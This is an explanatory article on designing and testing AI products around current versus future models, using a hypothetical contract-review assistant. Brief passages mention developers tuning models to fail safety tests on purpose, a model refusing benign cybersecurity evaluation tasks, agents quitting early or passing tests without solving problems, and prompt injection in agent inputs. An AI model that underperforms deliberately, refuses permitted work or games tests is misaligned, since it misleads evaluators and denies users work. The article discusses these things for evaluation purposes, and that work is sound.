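# Building AI Products for Today's Models or Tomorrow's, and Getting the Most from Today's

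## Models, harnesses and the choice between present and future capability

Most AI products run on a model that another company trained. The product's maker designs the instructions, the screens and the links to other software, and pays the model's developer for each use. Developers release more capable models every few weeks or months, so at the start of every project the maker must choose whether to design for what the current model can do or for what its successor should be able to do by launch. That choice depends on how much the current model can really do and how much the next one will add, and both are easy to misjudge.

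### What a model does, and what a harness adds

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In English a token averages about three quarters of a word, and developers usually charge by the token. The model stops learning when training ends, so it must be given anything else it needs for a particular job when it is used. Everything it receives then is its context. The context has a maximum size, which OpenAI's *Changelog* lists as 1 million tokens for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026.

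A hypothetical assistant reviews commercial contracts for company lawyers. A 30,000-word supply agreement is about 40,000 tokens and fits easily in the model's context window. The lawyers would also like to compare it with a thousand earlier agreements, but those total about 40 million tokens and do not fit, so the product has to choose which of them to give the model.

That is one job of the harness, meaning everything around the model that turns it into a working system. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who use the word scaffold, include in it:

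- tools such as a search function or a command line
- the rules for what enters the context and what drops out
- memory
- standing instructions and written guides to particular kinds of task
- calls to other models
- steps that compare several answers or have the model criticise its own draft

In the contract assistant, the harness would turn the PDF into text, fetch a few relevant past agreements and give the model a list of the clauses this client worries about. It would also run a loop in which the model outputs a request to look up a defined term, the software searches for it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A system that works through a task in this way is an agent.

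Customers always use a model through a harness, so a product's performance depends on both. The same harness can also help one model and hurt another. Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the harness on one public test improved some models' performance and worsened that of others. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), two members of the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said they now keep separate standing instructions for each model. The instructions for the newest are 80% shorter because examples that had helped older models were holding the newer ones back. How good a given model is at contract review therefore depends on the harness.

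### Ability that a first test can miss

Elicitation means drawing out abilities that a trained model already has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives examples such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to tools, and having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. For the contract assistant, it might mean telling the model to list every defined term before it judges the liability clause. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques improve a model about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

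The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scored in a given test and what it could score with a better setup. If the assistant finds 55 of 100 problem clauses on the first attempt, and 85 after a week of work on the instructions and the text conversion, the gap was at least 30 points. It may have been larger, since a second week of work might have raised the score further.

Just spending more on inference compute closes some of the gap. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Having the assistant read the contract five times and merge the findings uses roughly five times as much compute as reading it once. OpenAI sells a Pro version of GPT-5.5 for what its changelog calls "tougher problems that benefit from more compute". Since every token costs money, a harness usually enforces a token budget, the maximum number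 of tokens it may use on one task before it stops.

Capability overhang is ability that existing models have but existing products and users do not yet use, whereas the elicitation gap concerns one model in one test. If today's models could compare a new contract with a client's old ones, and no legal product offered this, that would be overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the term slightly differently, as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value people get from them. It reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computation for the model's thinking as the typical user. This figure measures use rather than value, and it comes from a company that sells computation, but it fits the idea that most people leave much of what models can do unused. Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) compares the lag to that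 of computers, which took about fifteen years to show up in productivity statistics because organisations had to change first. Overhang is attractive to a product team because exploiting it does not require a bet on a future model.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do unaided, uses the measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the test has over a hundred tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR times skilled people on most of them. It then runs the model, inside a harness, six times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time.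 The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.

GPT-5's two-hour figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knows the project well might finish a "two-hour" task in much less time.

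The more serious problem for the contract team is that horizons differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a two-hour horizon in programming would correspond to one to three minutes of clicking through screens. The team therefore can't infer from a model's software horizon how long a legal task it could handle.

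### Two opposite errors

Suppose the contract team runs its first test on twenty agreements in which lawyers have already marked the problems. The assistant misses the liability cap in nine of them, and several of its reports stop halfway. The team decides that the model cannot read contracts and shelves the project.

The logs would have shown that the PDF converter had dropped the schedules at the back, so the model never received those nine caps, and that a token limit left over from an earlier prototype was cutting the reports short. In its guidelines for testing agents, METR (2024) calls such failures spurious and gives similar examples: code that accidentally truncates the task instructions, a wrong limit that ends a run early, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR distinguishes these from real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult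 technical concept. If the assistant had received the whole contract and still misunderstood how an indemnity interacts with the cap, that might have been a real failure. METR offers the distinction as a rule of thumb, based on an informed guess that it had not tested by experiment. A better harness may fix even a real failure. But a team that does not check for spurious failures will blame the model for its own bugs, and a competitor may ship the same product on the same model.

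The team can also make the opposite error after a better test. It repairs the converter and finds that the assistant now reviews single contracts well but cannot be trusted to negotiate amendments with the other side over several days. The team is sure the next model will be able to, so it sells subscriptions to a negotiating assistant scheduled to launch in the autumn.

The plan can then fail in several ways. The model may come late. It may come on time and score much better in programming and mathematics but negotiate no better than the last one, which would not be surprising given how much ability varies between domains. Or the model may exist and do the job, but the team may be unable to use it. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 1818, on the test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) weights most heavily, where human performance is set at 1000.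 In the same notice, dated a week after the model's release, the firm reported that Fable 5 was "not currently available for use". The next best model scored 1638, so a product that needed Fable 5's higher performance had no model to run on.

One team can easily make both mistakes in turn. If a broken converter makes the present model look hopeless, the team waits for the next model as the obvious remedy. It then puts the new model into the same harness, and the model fails because the same pages are missing.

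Betting on a later model can still be reasonable. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that with the early 2025 model, she read every permission request closely and often refused. By July 2026, the newest model could build many features from a single instruction.

### How fast the models change

Starting in March 2023, GPT-4 spent 352 days at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than fifty tests. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, counted 17 more leaders from February 2024 through June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none lasted a hundred days. GPT-5.4 Pro, for instance, took first place on March 5, 2026, and lost it 49 days later to GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same company.

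The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the upheaval, because Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. A contract team might notice no difference on its own documents. But the small rises add up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering.

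Release dates give a similar picture for the whole of 2026. The OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date, a volunteer-run site. The Anthropic dates are calculated from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists earliest possible retirement dates for these models that fall one year after release.

| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February | | Claude Opus 4.6 (5th) |
| March | GPT-5.4 (5th) | |
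| April | GPT-5.5 (23rd) | Claude Opus 4.7 (16th) |
| May | | Claude Opus 4.8 (28th) |
| June | | Claude Fable 5 (9th) |
| July | GPT-5.6 (9th) | Claude Opus 5 (24th) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (3rd), GPT-6.1 Sol (29th) | Claude Fable 5.1 (1st), Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd) |
| November | GPT-6.2 (17th) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9th) |

OpenAI's releases came an average of 51 days apart, and Anthropic's came 40 days apart. Some of these releases did not improve on the company's top model. GPT-6.1 had no Astra version, and Anthropic's column mixes two product lines.

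A team cannot stay indefinitely with the model it knows, because providers withdraw old models. At the end of July, GitHub (2026) announced that its programming assistant, Copilot, would drop Claude Opus 4.6 on September 1, less than seven months after the model's release. Anthropic will keep Opus 4.6 until at least February 2027, and promises 60 days' notice before it retires any publicly released model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for its general models. It will shut down GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, sixteen months after release.

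All this matters more the longer a product takes to build. According to Wu, the time from an idea to a built product has fallen from six to twelve months to "maybe even a week". At seven weeks per leading model, three to seven leaders would come and go before a product launched on the old timetable. On the new one, most products would be finished while the model they started with was still in the lead.

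Wu's week is probably near the lower limit. It comes from a team that builds programming tools with its own programming tool, and she made an exception for infrastructure, where the details still need heavy attention. She also said that customers take a long time to build their own good tests. For the contract assistant, lawyers have to mark up sample agreements and clients have to approve how it handles confidential papers, and faster coding speeds up neither step. Even METR, which has its tasks ready, needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, up to about a quarter of a typical lead. A product like this may well still take months. If a build takes longer than the interval between models, the team is building for a future model even if it doesn't intend to, which is why people commonly advise building for the model six months away.

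### The same errors in safety testing

Organisations such as METR and AISI test models for dangerous abilities, including cyberattack, so they too must judge what a model can do now and what it might soon do. They can make both of the contract team's mistakes, but with different consequences. A product team that underrates a model loses a product, whereas an evaluator that does so may help a dangerous model get released with too few safeguards, and someone with a better harness could then find the abilities the test missed. Evaluators must also consider whether the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test on purpose, which is rarely a concern for product teams.

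For these reasons, METR's guidelines recommend fixing every spurious failure before scoring. Its example protocol also adds a safety margin for ability that later work might unlock. METR (2024) tried to estimate how large that margin should be in preliminary experiments on agents built with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Tests can also overrate a model, for instance if its training data included solutions to the test tasks, and METR advises checking for this. Overrating a model can lead to delay or unnecessary safeguards, which the developer can later remove. Underrating a dangerous model is harder to correct, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded or stolen.

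## Testing what the current model can do on the task

Public benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, seldom include the documents a particular customer works with or test for the mistakes that customer cares about. So the contract team has to build its own test from real agreements and run the whole product on it.

### Tasks and scoring

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide based on the company's own products and its work with customers, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Good sources of tasks include the checks staff already do by hand and, once the product has users, their complaints. For the contract assistant, a task is one agreement that a client received, with the list of problem clauses that lawyers found in it.

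The team also has to decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. "Reviews the contract well" is too vague to score. A workable rule might be that the assistant reports every clause on the lawyers' list, gives the right clause numbers and raises no more than two false alarms. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would agree on whether an answer passes. It also recommends writing a reference solution, an answer known to pass, to prove that the task is possible and the scoring works. Some of the contracts should have no problems, so that the team can measure how often the assistant raises false alarms.

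Software can check the clause numbers, but a lawyer or a second model has to judge whether an explanation is correct. Before relying on the second model, the team should compare its verdicts with lawyers' verdicts on a sample of explanations.

Faulty scoring can make a model look much less capable than it is. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found that the scoring software marked "96.12" wrong because the listed answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After the researcher fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. When a leading model fails a task on all of many attempts, Anthropic first suspects a fault in the task rather than in the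 model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a related fault in programming benchmarks, where tests written for one particular fix can reject other fixes that work.

A score also depends on more than the model. Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The difference reflects the models only if both ran with the same harness, environment, scoring and computing budget (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*). If each had its own tuned harness, the scores compare two complete products. The contract team is testing a complete product, so it should record the model version, instructions, tools and token limit with every score. Otherwise it won't know why next month's result differs from this month's.

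### Tuning tasks and held-back tasks

The team will improve its instructions by testing them on contracts, and some of the improvement will apply only to those contracts. For example, an instruction to look for the liability cap in Schedule 4 might help with one agreement but none of the others. The team therefore has to measure the final score on contracts it didn't use for tuning.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls mixing the two "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union. The network suggests using two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. These shares are only a starting point,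 since the number of tasks in each set matters more. If the contract team has 73 marked-up agreements, it could explore with 3, tune on 50 and hold back 20. Agreements written from the same template should all go into the same set, or the team will in effect have tuned on its final test.

Contracts already on the public web make poor test material because the model may have learned them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave such contamination as a reason to stop using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a solution passes if the project's automated tests succeed.

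In its 2025 elicitation protocol, AISI asks its researchers to treat every attempt to improve a model's performance as an experiment. They must first establish a baseline. For the contract assistant, this could be the model with the full contract and a one-paragraph instruction, so that the team can tell whether its elaborate harness adds anything. They must also choose their method of analysis and run a pilot study. The contract team might put three agreements through the whole process to check that files load and reports arrive complete. Researchers must also prevent data leakage by keeping information from the final test out of the tuning, and allow for differences between the tuning tasks and the test tasks.

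AISI's researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat failed experiments. A product team has another reason to do so, because if it tries twenty changes to the instructions and records only the best, that one may just have been lucky. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and treats its advice on the more intuitive parts, such as prompt design, as evolving norms.

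### How much a score can prove

On its first full run, the assistant passes 30 of the 50 tuning contracts, or 60%. A different 50 contracts would have given a somewhat different score. The usual estimate of this variation is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.07. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 percentage points, either way, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

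If new instructions raise the score by 5 points, the model has got only two or three more contracts right, which is too few to show that the instructions helped. The team would need about 370 contracts to narrow the confidence interval to 5 points either way.

It can do better by comparing the two versions contract by contract. Suppose the new instructions fix six contracts and break three. If the change made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about half the time. If they fix six and break none, the chance of a split that uneven falls to 1 in 32. A small test can therefore detect a large improvement, which is why Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough early on, when most changes to a product have large effects.

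The same product can also perform differently on the same task from one run to the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on its first attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on its third. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), six agents each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, and an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), these results imply that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36.

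An agent's overall score can also stay steady from run to run while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of one programming agent whose overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet of 32 test cases, the agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and gave mixed results on the other 16. For a product team, the mixed cases are the ones to investigate first.

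Running the assistant five times on each contract averages out this kind of luck, but the 250 runs still cover only 50 contracts. If the same 30 contracts pass every time, the 14-point uncertainty about other contracts remains. Repeated runs show whether the assistant is consistent, but the team needs to test more contracts to learn whether it will work for new clients.

When a team runs the same task repeatedly, it also has to decide whether the agent must succeed every time or only once. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. The 98% figure is relevant if someone can pick out the good answer, while the 42% figure is relevant to lawyers who rely on every report.

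Testers should also record each run's token use, cost and time. A version that passes on two more contracts but costs ten times as much may be a worse product, and a score from one token budget may not hold under another.

### Reading the transcripts and sorting the failures

A score doesn't show why a task failed. To find out, someone has to read the transcript, which is the full record of the model's messages, its requests to tools and what the tools returned.

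AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity puzzles. Newer models generally solved more puzzles. But in about 30% of one model's attempts, nearly every message was a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, although the model had never tried to solve the puzzles.

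Other models in the study tried for a while and then declared the task impossible or asked an absent user for help. Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set it to high. The researchers read only a sample of transcripts closely and used keyword searches and a second model to check more widely, so their figures for some of these problems are rough. They also did not establish how many failed attempts would have succeeded with a better setup.

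METR's 2024 guidelines distinguish spurious failures from real ones. A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, it recurs in the same direction, and one fix would work on almost any kind of task. Repeatedly stopping to ask for permission fits this description. Real failures, such as losing track of something the model read earlier, have no such obvious fix.

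METR also recognises that a fix for one kind of task may harm performance on another. The contract assistant might check every clause so carefully that it runs out of tokens on long agreements. Telling it to hurry would help with those but might make it less careful with short ones.

METR advises evaluators to use the tuning tasks to fix all spurious failures and work on the others. They can stop once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the held-back tasks, fix any spurious failures, and count the real ones against the model. This procedure, like the categories, was an informed guess, because METR had not yet used it in a full evaluation.

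The contract team reads its 20 failed transcripts and sorts them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | Typical case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 8 | The contract relies on a master agreement that the product never fetched | Fetch linked documents |
| Tool error | 4 | The search tool times out on long contracts | Repair the tool |
| Early stop | 3 | The assistant reviews half the clauses and asks whether to continue | Instruct it to finish |
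| Reasoning error | 5 | The assistant has every document but misreads how an indemnity affects the liability cap | None obvious |

Fixing the first three causes would raise the score by at most 15 contracts, from 30 to 45 out of 50, or 90%. The gain will probably be smaller, because the model may still misread the master agreement after receiving it. The model made a reasoning error in 5 of the 35 contracts where nothing else went wrong, or one in seven. At that rate, it would still fail on about two of the 15 contracts, and the score would be about 86%.

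Without any repairs, a better model might correct the five reasoning errors and perhaps the three early stops, but not the other 12 failures.

After the repairs, the team runs the 20 held-back contracts for the first time, and 16 pass. That is 80%, close enough to the expected 86% to give no sign of a problem. If only 10 had passed, the team should have suspected that it had fitted its instructions to the tuning contracts, which METR lists as a warning sign. But with only 20 contracts, the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the team would need to test many more before promising clients a particular accuracy.

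METR's guidelines differ from what a product team needs in one respect. They let an evaluator count a run with a spurious failure as a success, because the aim is to estimate what someone with a better setup could get from the model. The contract team has to fix the fault and rerun the task, since its clients will receive what the product actually produces.

### Relying on published tests

Reading studies of how well AI reviews contracts may not let a team skip some of this testing, because many published studies test models that are already out of date. For *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a large index of academic papers for work published between January 2022 and April 2026 on language models. They found 112,303 records and used a language model to identify 18,574 papers that had tested named models on practical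 tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

The study compared the strongest model each paper had tested with the strongest model publicly available at the time of the test, and measured the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points and was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have recently improved by 14 points a year, so the median gap amounts to about nine months of progress.

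The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Only 18% of the papers the auditors could read in full gave the test date, so the auditors assumed a date 180 days before publication for the rest. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. The median gap was 3.52 points in the 746 scorable papers that gave a date, but those papers may not be typical, since medical papers gave a date far more often than programming papers.

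Many papers also leave out settings that readers need to interpret the results. Where the full text was readable, 21% of papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on. In law, none of the 84 papers the auditors could check reported every applicable setting. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so their audit doesn't show how many conclusions would change. They also did not find that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones. Still, if the contract team reads that AI misses a third of liability clauses, it should find out which model the researchers tested, when, and with what tools before applying the figure to its own product.

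### When a pass is not good enough

A product can also pass a test and still produce work that nobody would use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this for programming. METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed the benchmark's automated tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change, without being told who or what had written it.

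METR mixed in 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had accepted years earlier. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such judgements vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the reviewers than with the automated tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

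Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the software or passed the tests without properly solving the original problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of passing the automated tests on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but it had an even chance of satisfying the reviewers only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. METR warns that these time horizon estimates are less stable than its usual ones because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

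METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems with code quality. The study covers only models released up to late 2025, all run in one harness. Its reviewers worked without the automated checks they normally use, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

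The contract team can run a small version of this check. It could mix the assistant's reports that passed the test with some written by colleagues, and ask lawyers who did not build the test which ones they would send to a client. The lawyers will probably reject some of their colleagues' reports too, and that rejection rate is the baseline for judging the assistant's.

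## Writing instructions and supplying context

Missing documents caused eight of the 20 failures in the contract team's first test, and stopping early caused three more. Better instructions and better-chosen documents might fix all eleven without switching models.

### Where each piece of text belongs

A harness assembles the context from several places. The prompt is the request for one task. The system prompt holds the product maker's standing instructions and goes to the model with every request. A standing instruction file does the same for one client or project. Programming agents look for this file in the project's folder, where it is usually named AGENTS.md or, in Claude Code, CLAUDE.md. A tool description states what a tool does and what input it takes. For other documents, the model sees only a name or short summary until it opens them. Anthropic calls packaged guides of this kind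 skills.

| Place | When the model receives it | What the contract team might put there |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | With one task | The agreement, and which side the client is on |
| System prompt | With every request | What the product does, who reads the reports, what counts as a problem clause |
| Standing instruction file | With every request for one client | "This client never accepts uncapped liability" |
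| Tool description | Whenever the tool is available | "Give a defined term; returns the clause that defines it" |
| Document loaded when needed | When the model opens it | A guide to reviewing data-protection schedules |

Whether to put text in the system prompt or in a separate document depends mainly on how often the model needs it. Suppose a data-protection guide is 3,000 tokens long and applies to one contract in ten. An agent normally sends its context back to the model at every step, so a guide in the system prompt adds 90,000 tokens over a 30-step review. Providers charge less for text that repeats unchanged at the start of each request, but the model still has to process it. As a separate document that the model opens only when needed, the guide adds almost no tokens to the nine reviews in ten that don't use it.

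The drawback is that the model may not load the guide when it needs it. A rule that must never fail, such as a ban on contacting the other side, therefore belongs in the system prompt even if it rarely matters. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out that loading on demand is also slower than having the material ready. It suggests that legal and financial work, where the material changes less, may suit a mixture, with some text supplied at the start and the rest found as the model works.

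Programming agents already mix the two. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven such agents' source code, describes how Mistral Vibe puts the project's main instruction file in the prompt and adds a subfolder's own file only when the model reads something in that subfolder. Another agent, Hermes, scans every instruction file for prompt injection (text planted to hijack the model) and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A contract assistant faces a similar risk, since the other side wrote much of what it reads.

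Good tool design can replace instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) gives the example of a to-do list tool whose status field accepts only "pending", "in_progress" or "completed". These options suggest how to use the tool, so the prompt needs no worked examples. The contract team could give its reporting tool a required field for the clause number and drop the paragraph reminding the model to include one.

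Anthropic also advises keeping CLAUDE.md short and using most of it for things a newcomer would get wrong, rather than for what the model can find in the files. The contract team, for example, would describe the client's unusual filing system but not explain what an indemnity is.

### How Anthropic shortened Claude Code's instructions

The same article, which Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic published on July 24, 2026, describes the best-known recent case of cutting a prompt. Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt that Claude Code sends to its most advanced models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5, and reports no measurable loss on its programming tests.

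The old prompt told the model to "default to writing no comments" (the notes programmers leave in code for other people) and to keep any it did write to "one short line max". It also banned planning documents unless the user asked for them. In place of these rules, the new prompt has a single instruction: "Write code that reads like the surrounding code", including in how heavily it is commented and how it names things.

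The old rule was wrong for some users, since complicated code can need a long comment and some people want full documentation. Anthropic accepted those errors because older models often wrote incorrect comments without the rule. The new rule gives different results in different projects, but it only works if the model can judge what the surrounding code needs.

Shihipar gives several reasons for the cuts, the first of which is that rules conflicted. Transcripts of Anthropic's own use showed single requests containing both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", one from the system prompt and the other from a skill or the user. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but it had to reason through the contradiction. Cat Wu, also of the Claude Code team, gave Willison another example. The prompt had told the model to always verify changes to a screen, which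 makes little sense when a user wants a quick fix to one line of wording. The team now asks for a check after "larger changes", but Wu was not satisfied with that either, because it doesn't define what counts as large.

Examples were also a problem because they narrowed what the newest models tried. Earlier models sometimes needed an instruction in both the system prompt and the tool description, but the newest models didn't, so Anthropic could delete the copy in the system prompt.

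Some of the removed text still exists elsewhere. Anthropic moved its instructions on code review and verification into skills, and Claude Code now searches for the full definitions of some tools only when it needs them. The 80% is therefore the reduction in the text sent with every request, and Anthropic deleted less than that.

An outside check supports the basic claim. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, by a newsletter writer who captured the prompts Claude Code sends, reports that the version for Opus fell from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on (a 69% cut) and to 514 with it off (81%). Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received 2,094 words, including the old ban on comments, so the "new rules" did not apply even to every Claude 5 model.

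Anthropic's account gives much less evidence. It includes no test names, no scores and no estimate of the smallest loss its tests could have detected. Benchmark scores can vary by several points between identical runs, so a loss of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Anthropic also didn't publish an ablation, in which a team removes one part at a time and retests, so readers can't tell which deletions helped, which had no effect and which did slight harm that others offset. In the interview, Wu described a collection of outside tests and a larger internal one, mostly measuring whether the model completes well-defined programming tasks. She said the team does not have "complete confidence" that a given change to the prompt is an improvement.

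OpenAI has reported something similar, with more figures but no more detail about the tests. In advice for GPT-5.6 that Willison quotes, it recommends removing repeated instructions and examples. In a sample of its internal tests of programming agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut costs by 33–67%.

Both companies tested programming, where the model can run its code and see whether it works. Outside programming, prompts have not always shrunk. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the published instructions for Anthropic's general chat product. The newer version dropped a few rules, such as one against saying "genuinely" and "honestly", presumably because the model had stopped overusing them. But it gained a section on eating disorders, a much longer one on child safety, and advice on when to act without asking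 questions first.

The two cases are compatible if one separates instructions that make up for a model's weaknesses from those that state what the product's maker wants. A better model makes the first kind unnecessary, but the prompt must still state, for example, that a particular client never accepts uncapped liability.

### Instruction files under test

Researchers have tested standing instruction files more carefully than system prompts. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from popular open-source projects and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent tried every task both without an instruction file and with one generated by a model. The agents also tried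 the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files.

Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. Costs rose more clearly, by 20–23% with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

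The files did change how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a particular tool for installing packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, but otherwise they almost never used it. They also ran more tests and read more of the project. Most files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents find the right code sooner, presumably because agents could find it themselves. The study covered only Python, which models know well, and each agent tried each task once in each condition.

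*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared always loading the file with letting the agent fetch project notes when needed. It tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 17, with three runs in each condition.

| Condition | Claude Code, tasks passed | Codex, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| File always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
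| Notes fetched when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

None of the differences was significant, but the study was too small to detect anything except a very large effect. By Khatri's own calculation, it would have detected even a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. For two of the three projects, the notes were 10 to 18 times longer than the file, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of how the agent received the text from the effect of its length.

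The study helps explain why the files made so little difference. In the nearly passing runs that Khatri examined, the agents failed because of programming errors or poor design choices, which no fact about the project would have fixed. The file did seem to help in one case, where it included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code then ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from five tasks, and there was no similar effect with Codex.

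Anthropic recommends putting that kind of warning in the file. Both studies suggest leaving out most of the rest, at least for programming agents, which can open any file in the project. But the contract assistant cannot find a master agreement that the product never made available, so giving it more information may help far more than it did in these studies.

### Step-by-step instructions, examples and personas

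For years, the standard advice for hard questions was to ask the model to think step by step, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that the measured benefit depends heavily on what the researcher compares it with. They tested 36 models, mostly small ones with downloadable weights, on questions in mathematics, logic and language.

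Each model answered every question in three ways. The first prompt asked it to reason step by step, and the second asked for only the final answer. In the third, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer and limited the model to 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

The models often reasoned even when told not to. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, was the most accurate of the 36 on the mathematics tests. With its reasoning mode off, it still wrote a long answer 79% of the time when asked for only the answer on a set of competition problems. Chain-of-thought prompting improved its score by 16.0 points over the answers the researchers cut short, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when simply asked.

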